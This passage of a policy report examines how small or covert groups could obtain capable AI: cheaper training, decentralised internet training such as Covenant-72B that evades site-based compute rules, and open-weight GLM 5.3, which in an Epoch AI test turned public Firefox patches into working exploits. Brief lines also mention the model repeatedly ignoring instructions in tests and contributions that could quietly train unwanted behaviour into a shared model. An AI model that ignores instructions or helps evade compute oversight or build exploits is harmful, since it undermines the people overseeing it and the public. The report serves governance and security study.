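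More recent evidence from Marin points to a faster fall. The team trained a model with 32 billion parameters in the summer of 2025. Snowball, trained about a year later, used a tenth of the compute. Feuer reports that even before post-training, Snowball beat the older model on the tests that accompanied that model's release. This suggests an *r* of 10 or more from better methods and data alone.

That figure doesn't represent the whole field. Part of Marin's gain came from switching to a mixture of experts, a design other developers were already using, so the team was partly catching up. Theoretical gains also shrink on real machines. According to Hall, an earlier Marin mixture of experts was 6.7 times as efficient as the team's previous recipe in theory but 3.6 times as efficient in practice. But a group that wants to copy older abilities would also be catching up, so Marin's experience may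 be a better guide to that group's prospects than the industry average.

Hardware prices have recently risen. CoreWeave rented out four GB200s for $55.08 an hour in December 2026, 31 percent more than the $42.00 listed in its *Instance Pricing* a year earlier. Woodward and Rogoyski describe material shortages of AI chips and memory. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given result threefold in a year while the price of compute rises by 31 percent, *r* is only 2.3, and the wait in the hundredfold example grows from 4.2 years to 5.6. Prices may fall again when supply catches up.

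A range of 3 to 10 seems reasonable for general language models, with lower values possible while chips are scarce. Narrow models can fall far outside this range. Open Athena reports that MarinDNA, a sister project's 1-billion-parameter model of genetic sequences, is competitive with the 40-billion-parameter Evo 2 at judging genetic variants, despite using about 1,980 times less training compute. This is only one comparison, and MarinDNA may not match Evo 2 at other tasks, but it illustrates why a limit on large training runs does little to restrict specialised models in biology.

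### Could a group train last year's model?

People sometimes summarise the access effect by saying that a small group can train last year's best model. The formula can test this, with one addition. Last year's model is cheaper to train now than it was then, and it was also a less expensive model in the first place, because the leaders' spending keeps rising. If their spending grows by a factor of *g* each year, a budget B matches the frontier of L years ago, where

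L = ln(C/B) ÷ ln(*g* × *r*)

and C is the cost of a frontier run today.

At the list price per operation for Marin's run, 10²⁷ FLOP would cost about $8 billion, or 400 times $20 million. If *g* is 3, which is within Woodward and Rogoyski's range, $20 million matches the frontier of 2.7 years ago with *r* at 3, or 1.8 years ago with *r* at 10. On the same assumptions, last year's frontier model would cost between $270 million and $900 million, which is between almost a fifth and more than half of Aum's fortune.

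A group whose budget stays the same also falls further behind, by half a year every year if *g* and *r* are both 3, even though its own models keep improving. Whether this performance effect is reassuring depends on what the group wants. Dial makes a related point about Marin's own goals: a product meant to be everyone's first choice is worth little unless it is the best, but a model built to approach the frontier loses value only gradually as its quality drops. An attacker isn't trying to win customers, so a two-year-old model may be good enough.

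These calculations cover only the final pretraining run. They leave out data, skill, experiments and failed attempts, which are often said to take more resources than the run itself. Most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 did go to experiments, but Marin's earlier work took less compute than its largest run, at least judging by the sizes of its main runs. Its 32-billion-parameter model took roughly half as much compute as the 535-billion-parameter one. The two mixtures of experts that came before the largest run together took about 9 percent as much, and the series of small models that tested the final recipe took about 1 percent, by Huxiu's account. OpenAI has to search for methods that nobody has found yet, while Marin could start from a large published literature, as could any group that copied Marin.

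Pretraining data was also cheap. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how the team started with 152 open datasets totalling 25.25 trillion tokens, most of which came from a handful of open-source labs. The work was in cleaning and mixing them. The team removed 2.13 trillion tokens of duplicates, sorted the rest by topic and quality, and ran just over 1,000 small training experiments to learn how often to use each kind of text. The code and the results of those experiments are public, so a later group could skip most of this work.

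Skill is a bigger obstacle, as the 32-billion-parameter run shows. On most days, one person kept it going. It ran on a patchwork of borrowed chips, some of which the provider could take back at any time, and it suffered repeated loss spikes (sudden jumps in the model's error). The Marin team wrote in its retrospective that some outsiders it asked about the spikes said the run was doomed, while others found them acceptable. The team "somehow limped across the finish line", in Hall's words, after changing the model's design partway through and moving to more stable hardware.

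By 2026 the same project had ten people and much better software. Hall, one of its two founders, missed the preparations for the 535-billion-parameter run because he was on holiday and then ill, but his absence made almost no difference. When machines failed, the system recovered automatically.

Making the run this stable took a month of looking for problems on the new hardware. Dial describes a faulty calculation that occurred about once in 10,000 training steps, and only in one run out of ten. A short test would probably miss it, but over the full run's roughly 390,000 steps, an affected run would have hit it about 40 times. In another test, the team raised one learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, by only 20 percent, and the largest disturbance in that part of the model rose from 6 times the typical size to 60 times.

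Aum's leaders, who skipped basic tests and overruled their engineers, would have been bad at this kind of work. Secrecy would have made it harder still, because a hidden group could not ask the whole field for advice as the Marin team could. But Marin has published its mistakes and fixes, so a group that followed the finished recipe closely would avoid many of the same mistakes.

Marin had the most trouble keeping up in post-training. Much of a recent model's skill at programming and long tasks comes from reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which a model attempts tasks and an automatic process rewards its successes. Feuer writes that very little high-quality data for reinforcement learning is public. The public software for it is also immature compared with what frontier labs use. Other new companies get around this by buying private datasets from brokers and hiring large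 engineering teams. A non-state group could buy data too, but it would have to deal with more people who might ask questions.

The claim about last year's model therefore holds only for small models. A competent team with around a million dollars for compute can train a model about as good as the best small open-weight models of nine to fifteen months earlier. Training a model that matches last year's frontier would take hundreds of millions of dollars, and post-training data and methods that the leading developers keep to themselves.

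Developers have already published most of the models that a small team can hope to match, and Snowball itself is free to download. Training from scratch would therefore make sense for a group planning misuse only if it wanted something the published models lack, such as knowledge that their developers had deliberately left out of the training data. Even then, training a published model a little further would usually be much cheaper.

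## Covenant-72B: a model trained over the internet by separate participants

Covenant-72B, a language model with 72 billion parameters, was trained on servers that belonged to different owners and exchanged data over the internet, whereas Marin's largest model was trained on eleven racks of chips in one data centre. A group that trains a model over the internet doesn't need a single large site, which is the hardest part of a training run to hide.

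The company Covenant AI organised the run with researchers from Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. Anyone could join without permission if they had a server with at least eight B200s, Nvidia data-centre chips more than twice as fast as the H100. Participants earned rewards through Bittensor, a network built on a blockchain (a public ledger that many computers maintain together).

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, count at least 70 participants over the whole run, but far fewer worked at the same time. On average, 24.4 participants were submitting work, and the system used work from 16.9 of them, with a maximum of 20. Lidin and colleagues counted account numbers on the blockchain, and they treat 70 as a minimum because an account can change hands. The figure could also be too high if one owner held several accounts.

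The model trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens and uses all its parameters for every token, so the usual rule gives

6 × (72×10⁹) × (1.1×10¹²) ≈ 4.8×10²³ FLOP.

Training Covenant-72B took about a fifth as much computing as Marin's largest run and perhaps a two-thousandth as much as a frontier run in late 2026. The published settings imply that it took around 80 days. Renting the roughly 195 chips in use at any one time for that long would have cost about $5 million at $13.77 an hour per chip, which CoreWeave was charging for a similar chip in December 2026.

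### Why the internet is too slow for ordinary training

When many computers train one model in the usual way, each holds a copy of the weights and works on different text. After every step, they exchange their proposed corrections, one number for each weight, and apply the average. If they skip the exchange, the copies soon diverge into different models.

For Covenant-72B, the corrections amount to 72 billion numbers of 32 bits each, or 2.3 trillion bits. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits a second, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). At that speed, sending the corrections once takes about 11 hours, and sending them after each of the run's roughly 165,000 steps would have taken about 200 years. Even at a gigabit a second, each upload would take 38 minutes, compared with 40 seconds to compute the step.

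Data centres avoid this with special cables. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) put the speed of the links between servers at tens of gigabytes a second, fast enough to move the same corrections in seconds. These cables are cheap only over short distances, which is one reason large training runs have stayed in large buildings.

### How the participants trained one model

Covenant-72B relied on DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", which Douillard and colleagues published in 2023. Each participant starts from the same weights and trains alone for many steps before sending anything to the others. Covenant-72B's participants trained for 30 steps, which took 20 minutes, between exchanges. This cut the number of exchanges by a factor of 30 compared with exchanging after every step.

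After the 30 steps, each participant subtracts its new weights from the old ones. If θ stands for the shared weights at the start of the round and θᵣ for participant r's weights at the end of it, then

Δᵣ = θ − θᵣ.

Researchers call Δᵣ a pseudo-gradient. A gradient specifies how to change each weight in a single training step, and the pseudo-gradient does the same for a whole round. It still contains 72 billion numbers, so it needs compressing.

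The compression comes from SparseLoCo, a later version of DiLoCo. It divides most of the pseudo-gradient into blocks of 64 by 64 numbers and keeps only the 64 largest of the 4,096 in each block. It stores each of those numbers as 2 bits for a rough value and 12 for its position in the block. This shrinks a block from 131,072 bits to 896, a factor of 146, and the whole message is about 2 gigabytes. A home connection could upload that in under four and a half minutes.

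Each participant keeps the 63 out of every 64 numbers it doesn't send, because losing them for good would do a lot of damage. It multiplies them by 0.95 and adds them to the next round's pseudo-gradient. Suppose one weight should change by 0.01 in every round, which is too little to be sent. The total grows to 0.0195 in the second round and 0.0285 in the third, and continues to grow until it is large enough to send.

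Everyone then downloads the compressed messages and averages them. The new shared weights are

θ_new = θ − α × (average of the compressed Δᵣ),

where α sets the size of the step. It was 1 for most of the run. As a small example, suppose that one weight starts at 0.50 and three participants end the round with 0.44, 0.47 and 0.47. Their changes are 0.06, 0.03 and 0.03, the average is 0.04, and all three start the next round from 0.46. Late in training, when progress had begun to stall, the team lowered α to 0.65, which in this example would give 0.474.

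### Checking strangers' work

A project open to anyone will admit people who send bad contributions, whether by mistake, to collect rewards without doing the work, or to damage the model. Covenant guards against this with a program called Gauntlet, which measures the model's error on a small sample of text before and after applying one participant's contribution. A useful contribution lowers the error. Testing everyone in every round would take a lot of computation, so Gauntlet tests a few participants each time and keeps a running ranking, similar to chess ratings.

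Gauntlet also checks for copying. Each participant has its own portion of the training text, and an honest contribution should improve the model more on that portion than on randomly chosen text. If it improves the model more on the random text, the participant gets a negative score. Gauntlet also rescales the contributions so that no participant can dominate the average by sending very large numbers.

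These checks guard against poor work better than against deliberate sabotage. A contribution that lowers the error on ordinary text could still train unwanted behavior into the model, and a test of average error might not reveal it. Nobody reported such an attack on Covenant-72B, but a group that wanted a model for a serious purpose would have reason to worry about strangers helping to train it.

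### What decentralised training costs

Exchanging and combining the updates took an average of 70 seconds after each 20 minutes of computing, so the chips were busy about 94.5 percent of the time. The figure was 82.1 percent for INTELLECT-1, an earlier model a seventh of the size that the company Prime Intellect also trained over the internet.

The 70 seconds probably depended on much faster connections than people have at home. Lidin and colleagues give limits of 500 megabits a second for downloads and 110 for uploads. But each participant had to download 2-gigabyte messages from up to 19 others, which would take as long as ten minutes at that speed. The timing makes more sense if the limits were in megabytes, which are eight times as large. A server with eight B200s is likely to be in a data centre, where such speeds are normal. At the stated speeds, the method would still have worked,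 but the chips would have been idle for more than a third of the time.

The chips whose work Covenant used were about as productive as Marin's similar chips. The published settings imply 5×10¹⁴ useful operations per second for each of these chips, including pauses, against 4.7×10¹⁴ for Marin's. Marin's mixture-of-experts design is harder to run efficiently, so this doesn't mean that training over the internet is as efficient as training in a data centre. Covenant also discarded a good deal of work, because it kept more participants active than it needed so that a replacement was ready whenever one dropped out. On average it used only 69 percent of the active participants, and counting the unused chips lowers the figure to about 3.5×10¹⁴.

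Splitting training among separate participants also makes each operation less useful. Epoch AI cites experiments in which increasing the number of DiLoCo participants from one to eight had the same effect as losing a third of the compute. If that trend continued to 10,000 participants, a run would need six times as much compute as one in a data centre to achieve the same result. With 20 participants, it would need about 1.8 times as much, although SparseLoCo's developers found that their method did better than DiLoCo in their tests.

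### How good the model was

Lidin and colleagues compared Covenant-72B with Llama 2 70B, from Meta, and K2, from the open research project LLM360. Both are similar in size to Covenant-72B and were trained conventionally in data centres. The scores below are the percentages of correct answers before the models were trained for conversation.

| | Covenant-72B | K2 | Llama 2 70B | INTELLECT-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
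| Parameters | 72 billion | 65 billion | 70 billion | 10 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion | 1 trillion |
| Where it trained | Internet | Data centre | Data centre | Internet |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 | 32.7 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 | 44.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 | 70.3 |
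| WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 | 63.3 |

MMLU questions have four possible answers, so guessing scores 25 percent. INTELLECT-1 scored not far above that, and Consilience, an unfinished 40-billion-parameter model from another internet project, scored 24.2 percent. Covenant-72B was the first model trained over the internet with open participation to score about as well on such tests as data-centre models of its size, and it used a little over half as much training compute as Llama 2.

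However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training over the internet. Covenant was trained on better-filtered web text than was available to Meta in 2023. Lidin and colleagues suggest that differences in data and training recipes explain most of the results where their model did worse, but the same differences could explain the results where it did better.

Llama 2 is also an old model to compare against. Meta released it in July 2023, more than two years before Covenant-72B was finished, and open-weight models improved greatly in between. The conversational version of Covenant-72B had results that would have been respectable in 2023 but are poor for 2026. It solved 26.3 percent of problems on MATH, a set of competition questions, compared with 19.1 percent for K2 and 10.7 percent for Llama 2. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, it scored 63.9 percent, compared with 79.0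 percent for K2.

### Could decentralised runs catch up with the frontier?

Epoch AI published its analysis in December 2025, while Covenant-72B was still training. The largest decentralised runs had used between 6×10²² and 6×10²³ FLOP, about 1,000 times less than the largest frontier models of the time, such as Grok 4. But they had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20 times a year, whereas frontier runs were growing about 5 times a year. If both trends held, the gap would narrow by a factor of four each year, and a gap of 1,000 would close in

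ln(1,000) ÷ ln(20/5) ≈ 5 years.

Epoch AI's own estimate is five and a half years, which means the middle of 2031.

Bandwidth probably wouldn't stop this growth. Epoch AI concluded that a frontier-sized run over the internet is likely to be technically feasible if a project combines the known ways of reducing communication. Ege Erdil, then a researcher there, thought that training a frontier model on a network of ordinary computers was almost impossible because the internet is too slow and unreliable, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Covenant-72B supports the more optimistic view, at least for networks of powerful servers, but its twenty servers are far fewer than the thousands a frontier run would need.

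The harder problem is getting enough chips. For years, people have hoped to borrow them from the public. *Towards Crowdsourced Training of Large Neural Networks using Decentralized Mixture-of-Experts* (Ryabinin and Gusev, 2020) pointed out that 100,000 desktop computers costing $2,500 each have far more raw power than a server cluster with the same total price of $250 million, though conventional training methods couldn't use that power efficiently. The desktops' owners have already paid for them, so a borrower wouldn't have to.

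Epoch AI uses two existing networks to judge how many machines a project might attract. Folding@home, which simulates how proteins move, is the largest volunteer computing project so far. At its peak it performed 2.43×10¹⁸ operations per second, more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined. At that speed, a network could complete a training run of 2×10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. That is over 40 times the computation used to train Covenant-72B and similar to that used for GPT-4, but only about a fiftieth of a frontier run in late 2026.

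Bitcoin gives a higher estimate than Folding@home of how much hardware a network could attract. Bitcoin mining machines are worth about $30 billion, enough to buy an AI site capable of a 3×10²⁷ FLOP training run. These machines can't train a language model, so the comparison only shows how much hardware a network can attract when it pays. Folding@home could appeal to people's wish to help medical research, while the owners of Bitcoin machines joined because they expected a profit. An AI network would also have to offer hardware owners something, and Covenant tried to do this with blockchain rewards.

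From these comparisons, Epoch AI estimates that decentralised runs could grow to between 50 and 5,000 times their 2025 size and that fast growth could last three to six years. These estimates are somewhat inconsistent, because at 20 times a year, a 50-fold increase takes about 16 months and a 5,000-fold increase takes less than three years. If the size limits are right, growth must slow sooner than Epoch AI suggests, which strengthens its main conclusion that decentralised projects are unlikely to reach the frontier this decade.

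### The 2026 runs and home computers

Growth at the old pace would have put the record for training over the internet near 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2026. Covenant-72B, at 4.8×10²³ FLOP, only fell within the range that Epoch AI had already described. Pluralis Research trained Pluralis-8B between 14 May and 23 June 2026 to test whether smaller and cheaper machines could train a model this way. It took 3.1×10²² FLOP, about a sixteenth as much as Covenant-72B.

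An ordinary graphics card can't hold a model of this size while training it. Avraham and colleagues therefore split their 8.6-billion-parameter model into seven stages and gave each participant one. Text enters at the first stage, each machine passes its results to a machine at the next stage, and corrections travel back through the stages in reverse order. The system shrinks these messages by a factor of 100. Every 20 steps, machines that hold the same stage also compare a random 5 percent of their weights in the background, so training doesn't have to pause.

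Over the 40 days, 330 outside machines took part, with at most about 60 running at once. They joined 669 times and left 607 times without stopping the run. For each unit of computing power, the run processed 63 percent as many tokens as a cluster of H100s would have. The final model predicted text nearly as well as a conventionally trained comparison model.

Pluralis describes the participants as mostly consumer graphics cards, and 55 percent of the machines used an RTX 4090 or RTX 5090, which are sold for gaming. Another 22 percent used the L40S, a data-centre card, and the rest used professional workstation cards. But a machine needed at least 80 gigabytes of main memory to join, more than most gaming computers have, and the median machine had 504 gigabytes. Many of the consumer cards were therefore probably in professional or rented servers rather than home computers. Pluralis also ran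 44 machines of its own, including all those that held the first and last stages.

CrowdGPT is much closer to a home project. In 2026 it released *Crowd-v1*, a model with about 658 million parameters whose weights were still random, and invited volunteers to train it with the project's software. At 20 tokens per parameter, training would take about 5×10¹⁹ FLOP. A single H100 could finish that in a day and a half, so the training doesn't require a group of volunteers.

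| Run | Training compute | Machines | Kind of chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 6×10²² FLOP | Up to 14 servers, by invitation | Data-centre (H100) |
| Covenant-72B | 4.8×10²³ FLOP | About 17 servers contributing at a time, open to anyone | Data-centre (B200) |
| Pluralis-8B | 3.1×10²² FLOP | About 60 outside machines at a time and 44 of the company's own | Mostly consumer cards |
| Crowd-v1 | Untrained at release | Volunteers' own computers | Whatever they have |

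Projects that trained larger models have relied less on home computers. Training Pluralis-8B took 40 days on about 100 machines, including the company's own. At the same rate, Marin's run would need more than 8,000 such machines for 40 days, and a frontier run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need over three million. These estimates don't account for the efficiency a network loses as it grows.

### What a covert group would gain

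A group that wanted to repeat Covenant-72B in secret could put about 20 servers in separate places. Each server would draw about 15 kilowatts, which an ordinary commercial building can supply, and no satellite would pick it out. The group would control every machine, so it wouldn't need Gauntlet or the spare participants. It would still need 160 advanced chips, several million dollars and engineers who understand a method that only a few teams have made work at this scale.

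If the group lacked the chips, it would have to attract outsiders, which is hard to do secretly. Covenant's participants could see which text they were training on, and each held a complete copy of the model. Pluralis's method gives each participant only part of the model, so the organiser could keep the finished model to itself. A group could also give strangers a false reason for the project. But it would have to advertise to them, pay them or inspire them, and they could leave. Fewer people took part in Covenant's run than the team had planned for, and the team had to extend the training schedule.

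Someone could also intervene through the central services these projects used. Covenant's participants exchanged their updates through the storage service of one American company, Cloudflare. Pluralis used a central program to decide which machines could join, and could expel any of them by not renewing its credentials. A determined group could replace these services with its own. But in practice, a small team still writes the software and runs each "decentralised" project, even though the chips are scattered.

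Spreading the chips out helps a covert group much less at frontier scale. The 300,000 H100-equivalents in the earlier estimate would fill nearly 17,000 servers like Covenant's. At 100 servers per site, the group would need about 170 sites, each drawing about as much power as Marin's run used. No single site would look unusual, but the group would still need $10 billion for the chips, as well as staff to maintain them.

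Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who described the access effect, make a similar argument in Transformer. They write that only about a dozen companies own enough chips for a frontier run, even across all their sites, and that governments could track their purchases. They also argue that small secret sites would need huge amounts of fibre-optic cable between them, and that laying it would reveal them. The point about ownership still holds, but the one about cables looks weaker after Covenant-72B, which made 30 times fewer exchanges and shrank each message 146-fold, cutting its traffic more than 4,000-fold.

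### The case that it undermines regulation

Some researchers are more worried, mainly about what companies and governments could do. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) distinguish distributed training, in which a developer links several of its own clusters, from decentralised training, in which a community pools its machines. A developer with plenty of chips could use distributed training to keep each cluster below the size at which rules apply, which the researchers call compute structuring. A run with no single location would also be harder to shut down, although they think export controls on chips remain useful.

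*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) raises the same concern about rules that depend on governments knowing where the large clusters are. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) goes further, warning that the physical detectability of frontier runs "could erode within a decade" if distributed training keeps scaling, though it acknowledges that nobody knows how far distributed training can keep up with the frontier.

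Some developers pursue decentralised training specifically to get around the concentration of computing power. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) cites Sastry and colleagues' case for regulating AI through chips, and presents decentralised training as a way to attack "this bottleneck directly". The aim is to let networks of smaller actors train capable models, and the method would work as well for a criminal network as for a university.

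Large companies are also improving these techniques for their own reasons. Google DeepMind's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) addresses chip failures during training. If each chip fails once a year, a system of 2.4 million chips has a failure every 13 seconds. In the paper's simulations, conventional training did useful work only 40 percent of the time, even when it could drop the failed parts and continue. Dividing the chips into 16 groups that train separately and regularly combine their results raised this to 86 percent. The paper gives the full algorithm, so anyone who wants to train across scattered sites can use it.

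Training over the internet will make rules based only on the size of a building easier to avoid, as some people worry. The actors best placed to avoid such rules already own thousands of chips, and few terrorist groups or sects ever will. However, a moderately rich group could train a model of Covenant's size on scattered servers, and no rule about large sites would apply to it. Rules that track the chips themselves would be less affected.

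Reinforcement learning could widen that exception. Most of the work is having a model attempt tasks, which separate machines can do with little communication. For INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines to generate attempts for a 32-billion-parameter model, and these used four times as much compute as the machines that updated the weights. The project started from an existing model, QwQ-32B, instead of pretraining its own. A group that did the same would need scattered chips only to train the skills it wanted to add.

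## GLM 5.3: a capable model that anyone can download

GLM 5.3 is a language model from the Chinese company Z.ai, also called Zhipu AI. Z.ai announced it on 14 August 2026 and published the weights soon afterwards. Anyone can download them for free, so a group needs only a machine that can run the model and doesn't have to train one in a data centre or over the internet.

Downloading GLM 5.3 saves a group a lot of money compared with training a similar model. Epoch AI estimates that GLM-4.7, an older and smaller Z.ai model, took 4.4×10²⁴ FLOP to train, nearly twice as much as Marin's largest run. That much computing would cost about $35 million at the list price of Marin's chips, and GLM 5.3 probably took more.

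Z.ai delayed releasing the weights by two weeks because it was worried about the model's hacking ability. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company wanted time to test and strengthen its safety controls, and that it let selected security partners use the model first. Since the release, the model card, *GLM-5.3*, has shown 410,074 downloads in a single month, though one user can download the model many times.

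GLM 5.3 has the same base model as GLM 5.2, which Z.ai published in June, and all of its improvement came from post-training. Z.ai calls the model's hacking skill "emergent" and says it developed faster than expected, but according to Axios, the company had deliberately trained the model to find security flaws by having it practise in controlled environments. Another developer with enough practice tasks and chips could have started from the published GLM 5.2 and tried the same training.

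### The machine it needs

The memory a model needs depends on how precisely the computer stores each parameter. Many users round the parameters to 4 bits each, which loses a little accuracy. Since a byte is 8 bits, a billion parameters then take up half a gigabyte. The RTX 5090, a top gaming card that cost under $2,500 in August 2025 according to Epoch AI, has 32 gigabytes. That would hold 64 billion parameters, but the card also needs room for the text it is working on, so the real limit is lower.

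GLM 5.3 has 753 billion parameters, so at 4 bits it needs

753 × 0.5 ≈ 377 gigabytes.

| Precision | Memory for the weights | H100s needed (80 GB each) | Price of those H100s at release | Gaming cards needed (32 GB each) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 1,507 GB | 19 | $646,000 | 48 |
| 8 bits | 753 GB | 10 | $340,000 | 24 |
| 4 bits | 377 GB | 5 | $170,000 | 12 |

Servers usually come with eight H100s, which would cost $272,000 at the release price, less than a hundredth of what Aum Shinrikyo spent on its nerve gas factory. They would have 263 gigabytes of memory free once the model is loaded. A group could also rent four GB200s, which have enough memory for the 4-bit version, for about $1,300 a day or $40,000 a month at CoreWeave's list price.

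Twelve gaming cards would cost at most $30,000 at the 2025 price, but few computers can hold that many, and splitting a model across them slows it down. Another cheap option is a workstation with several hundred gigabytes of ordinary memory, which can run GLM 5.3 at a tolerable speed because the model is a mixture of experts, like Marin's. SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2 / GLM-5.3* gives 40 billion active parameters for GLM-5, which has the same basic design. At 4 bits, the workstation has to read about 20 gigabytes of weights for each token. If its memory delivers 200 gigabytes a second, it can produce at most ten tokens a second. Z.ai's model card gives 115 tokens a second for GLM 5.3 as a hosted service.

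In September Z.ai also published GLM 5.3 Flash, a smaller version with 320 billion parameters. It needs 160 gigabytes of memory at 4 bits per parameter. jyn's *a year to fix security* puts the price of suitable hardware at $5,000 to $15,000, which many hobbyists could afford.

### Turning security fixes into attacks

The clearest evidence of what GLM 5.3 can do for an attacker comes from an experiment with the Firefox browser. Mozilla publishes security fixes in Firefox's source code before the new version reaches users. During this interval, called the patch gap, an attacker may be able to work out from a fix which flaw it repairs, then attack people who still have the old version. Few attackers could do this in the past because it took a lot of time and expertise.

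In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) describe how they and four colleagues at Epoch AI imitated an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources. They gave GLM 5.3 a version of Firefox, a few simple tools and only the information that was public when that version came out. According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), the researchers told the model at the start to look for fixes that had not yet shipped, and gave it no further help. Mozilla had described those fixes as ordinary improvements, so the model also had to recognise which ones mattered for security.

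The aim was to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer as soon as the page loaded. A criminal could use such a page to steal saved passwords. GLM 5.3 succeeded against all six versions that were current between 17 September and 26 October 2026, using about $1,000 of compute for each. The researchers allowed up to 48 hours per version, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours.

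The $1,000 figure excludes preparation. The team spent more than $100,000 on Firefox, or about $17,000 for each of six versions, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. A real attacker could skip some of the research but would still have to set up a similar environment, and a beginner might not know how. Even so, many criminal groups could afford $100,000.

The six successes are also not fully independent, because all the attacks on the most recent versions combined a flaw from the patch gap with the same unpublished flaw. Ament and colleagues reported the unpublished flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October. They expect the fix to make later attacks harder. They also spent about another $100,000 trying to attack Google's Chrome browser and failed, but they don't regard this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe from open-weight models. They expected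 Kimi K3.1 Pro, another open-weight model due in November, to be better at this kind of work.

To commit a crime with a working exploit, an attacker would still have to bring victims to the page, use what it collects and avoid arrest. The attack would also go out of date quickly because Firefox now ships updates every week. However, neither Z.ai nor any other provider stopped the experiment. The team used hosted copies of GLM 5.3 and presented the task as a security exercise, but otherwise its requests looked just like a real attacker's.

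Other tests show a model that finds flaws very well and is weaker at exploiting them. Z.ai published these scores:

| Test | GLM 5.3 | GLM 5.2 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding known flaws, percent) | 84.5 | 77.2 | 83.8 | 83.6 |
| ExploitBench (developing exploits, average score out of 100) | 54.4 | 24.4 | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| ExploitGym (exploits completed in six hours, out of 869) | 130 | 39 | 247 | 293 |

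The security company Irregular tested GLM 5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. The model completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In separate tests, it repeatedly ignored instructions. A model that completes an attack once in several attempts may be good enough for a criminal who can keep trying, but it is less useful to a group that gets only one chance.

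### How far open models lag behind

To measure how far open models lag behind closed ones, researchers give both the same tests, find the closed models that score about as well as the best open one, and count the months between their releases. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), does this for GLM 5.2. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM 5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. In longer attacks on simulated company networks, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which is seven months older than GLM 5.2. AISI therefore puts the lag at 4 to 7 months. Its earlier tests, of open models released between January and September 2025, found a lag of 6 to 10 months.

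CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also found GLM 5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 at hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several other measurements.

| Measured by | Date | What the tests covered | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | August 2025 | General ability, models that fit one gaming card | 6–12 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | 3 months |
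| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| CAISI | 2026 | General ability of GLM 5.2 | About 6 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Furniture assembly from photographs | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index of general ability. The four-month lag corresponds to eight points on this index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The delay was similar two years ago. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes how DeepSeek V3 matched GPT-4o in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o came out.

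Differences of two or three months between these figures may not mean much, because the organisations use different tests and a model can do well on one set and badly on another. For example, AISI and CAISI both place GLM 5.2 level with a closed model from February 2026. Epoch AI's estimated lag of 6 to 7 months, counted back from August, would put the much stronger GLM 5.3 level with closed models from around the same date.

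A comparison by Anthropic makes GLM 5.3 look more advanced. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, write that GLM 5.3 can build complete exploits on its own. Anthropic had announced this ability five months earlier as a first for Claude Mythos Preview, though the two models may not be equally good at it. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits when customers distrust open models, but the Firefox experiment supports its basic claim.

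All these lags measure the age of the closed models that open ones have already caught up with, so they don't show how long open models will take to catch up with today's best. In April 2026, AISI recorded some of the largest jumps in AI hacking ability that it has measured, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It warned that its result for GLM 5.2 did not predict when open models would make the same jump. Developers may also use a model internally before they release it, in which case counting from the release date understates the lag.

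A lag of half a year means that a patient group would not have to wait long for a downloadable model to match today's best closed models. Defenders have that long to fix the flaws that the closed models can find, before anyone can search for the same flaws in private.

### How developers with less compute keep up

Z.ai has succeeded with surprisingly little hardware. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as Z.ai and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, combined. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how companies with so much less compute stay close to the frontier.

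They could invent better methods than their rivals. DeepSeek has done some of this, and a shortage of chips gives a company a good reason to be efficient. But testing new ideas takes a lot of compute, and the richest companies can also hire the best researchers. OpenAI and Google developed many of the most important methods of the past decade, including reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

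Companies can also copy each other, because once one developer has shown that something works, others know it is worth trying. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several competitors produced their own within months. Copying still takes time, because the follower has to work out the details and then do its own training while the leader keeps advancing.

The most effective shortcut is probably distillation, in which a developer trains its model on text that a stronger model has written. The stronger model solves thousands of problems, and the weaker one learns to imitate its solutions. This can take surprisingly little text. About 4 billion tokens were enough to transfer much of the reasoning ability of DeepSeek-R1, an open model from January 2025. By the usual rule, training a 32-billion-parameter model on that much text takes

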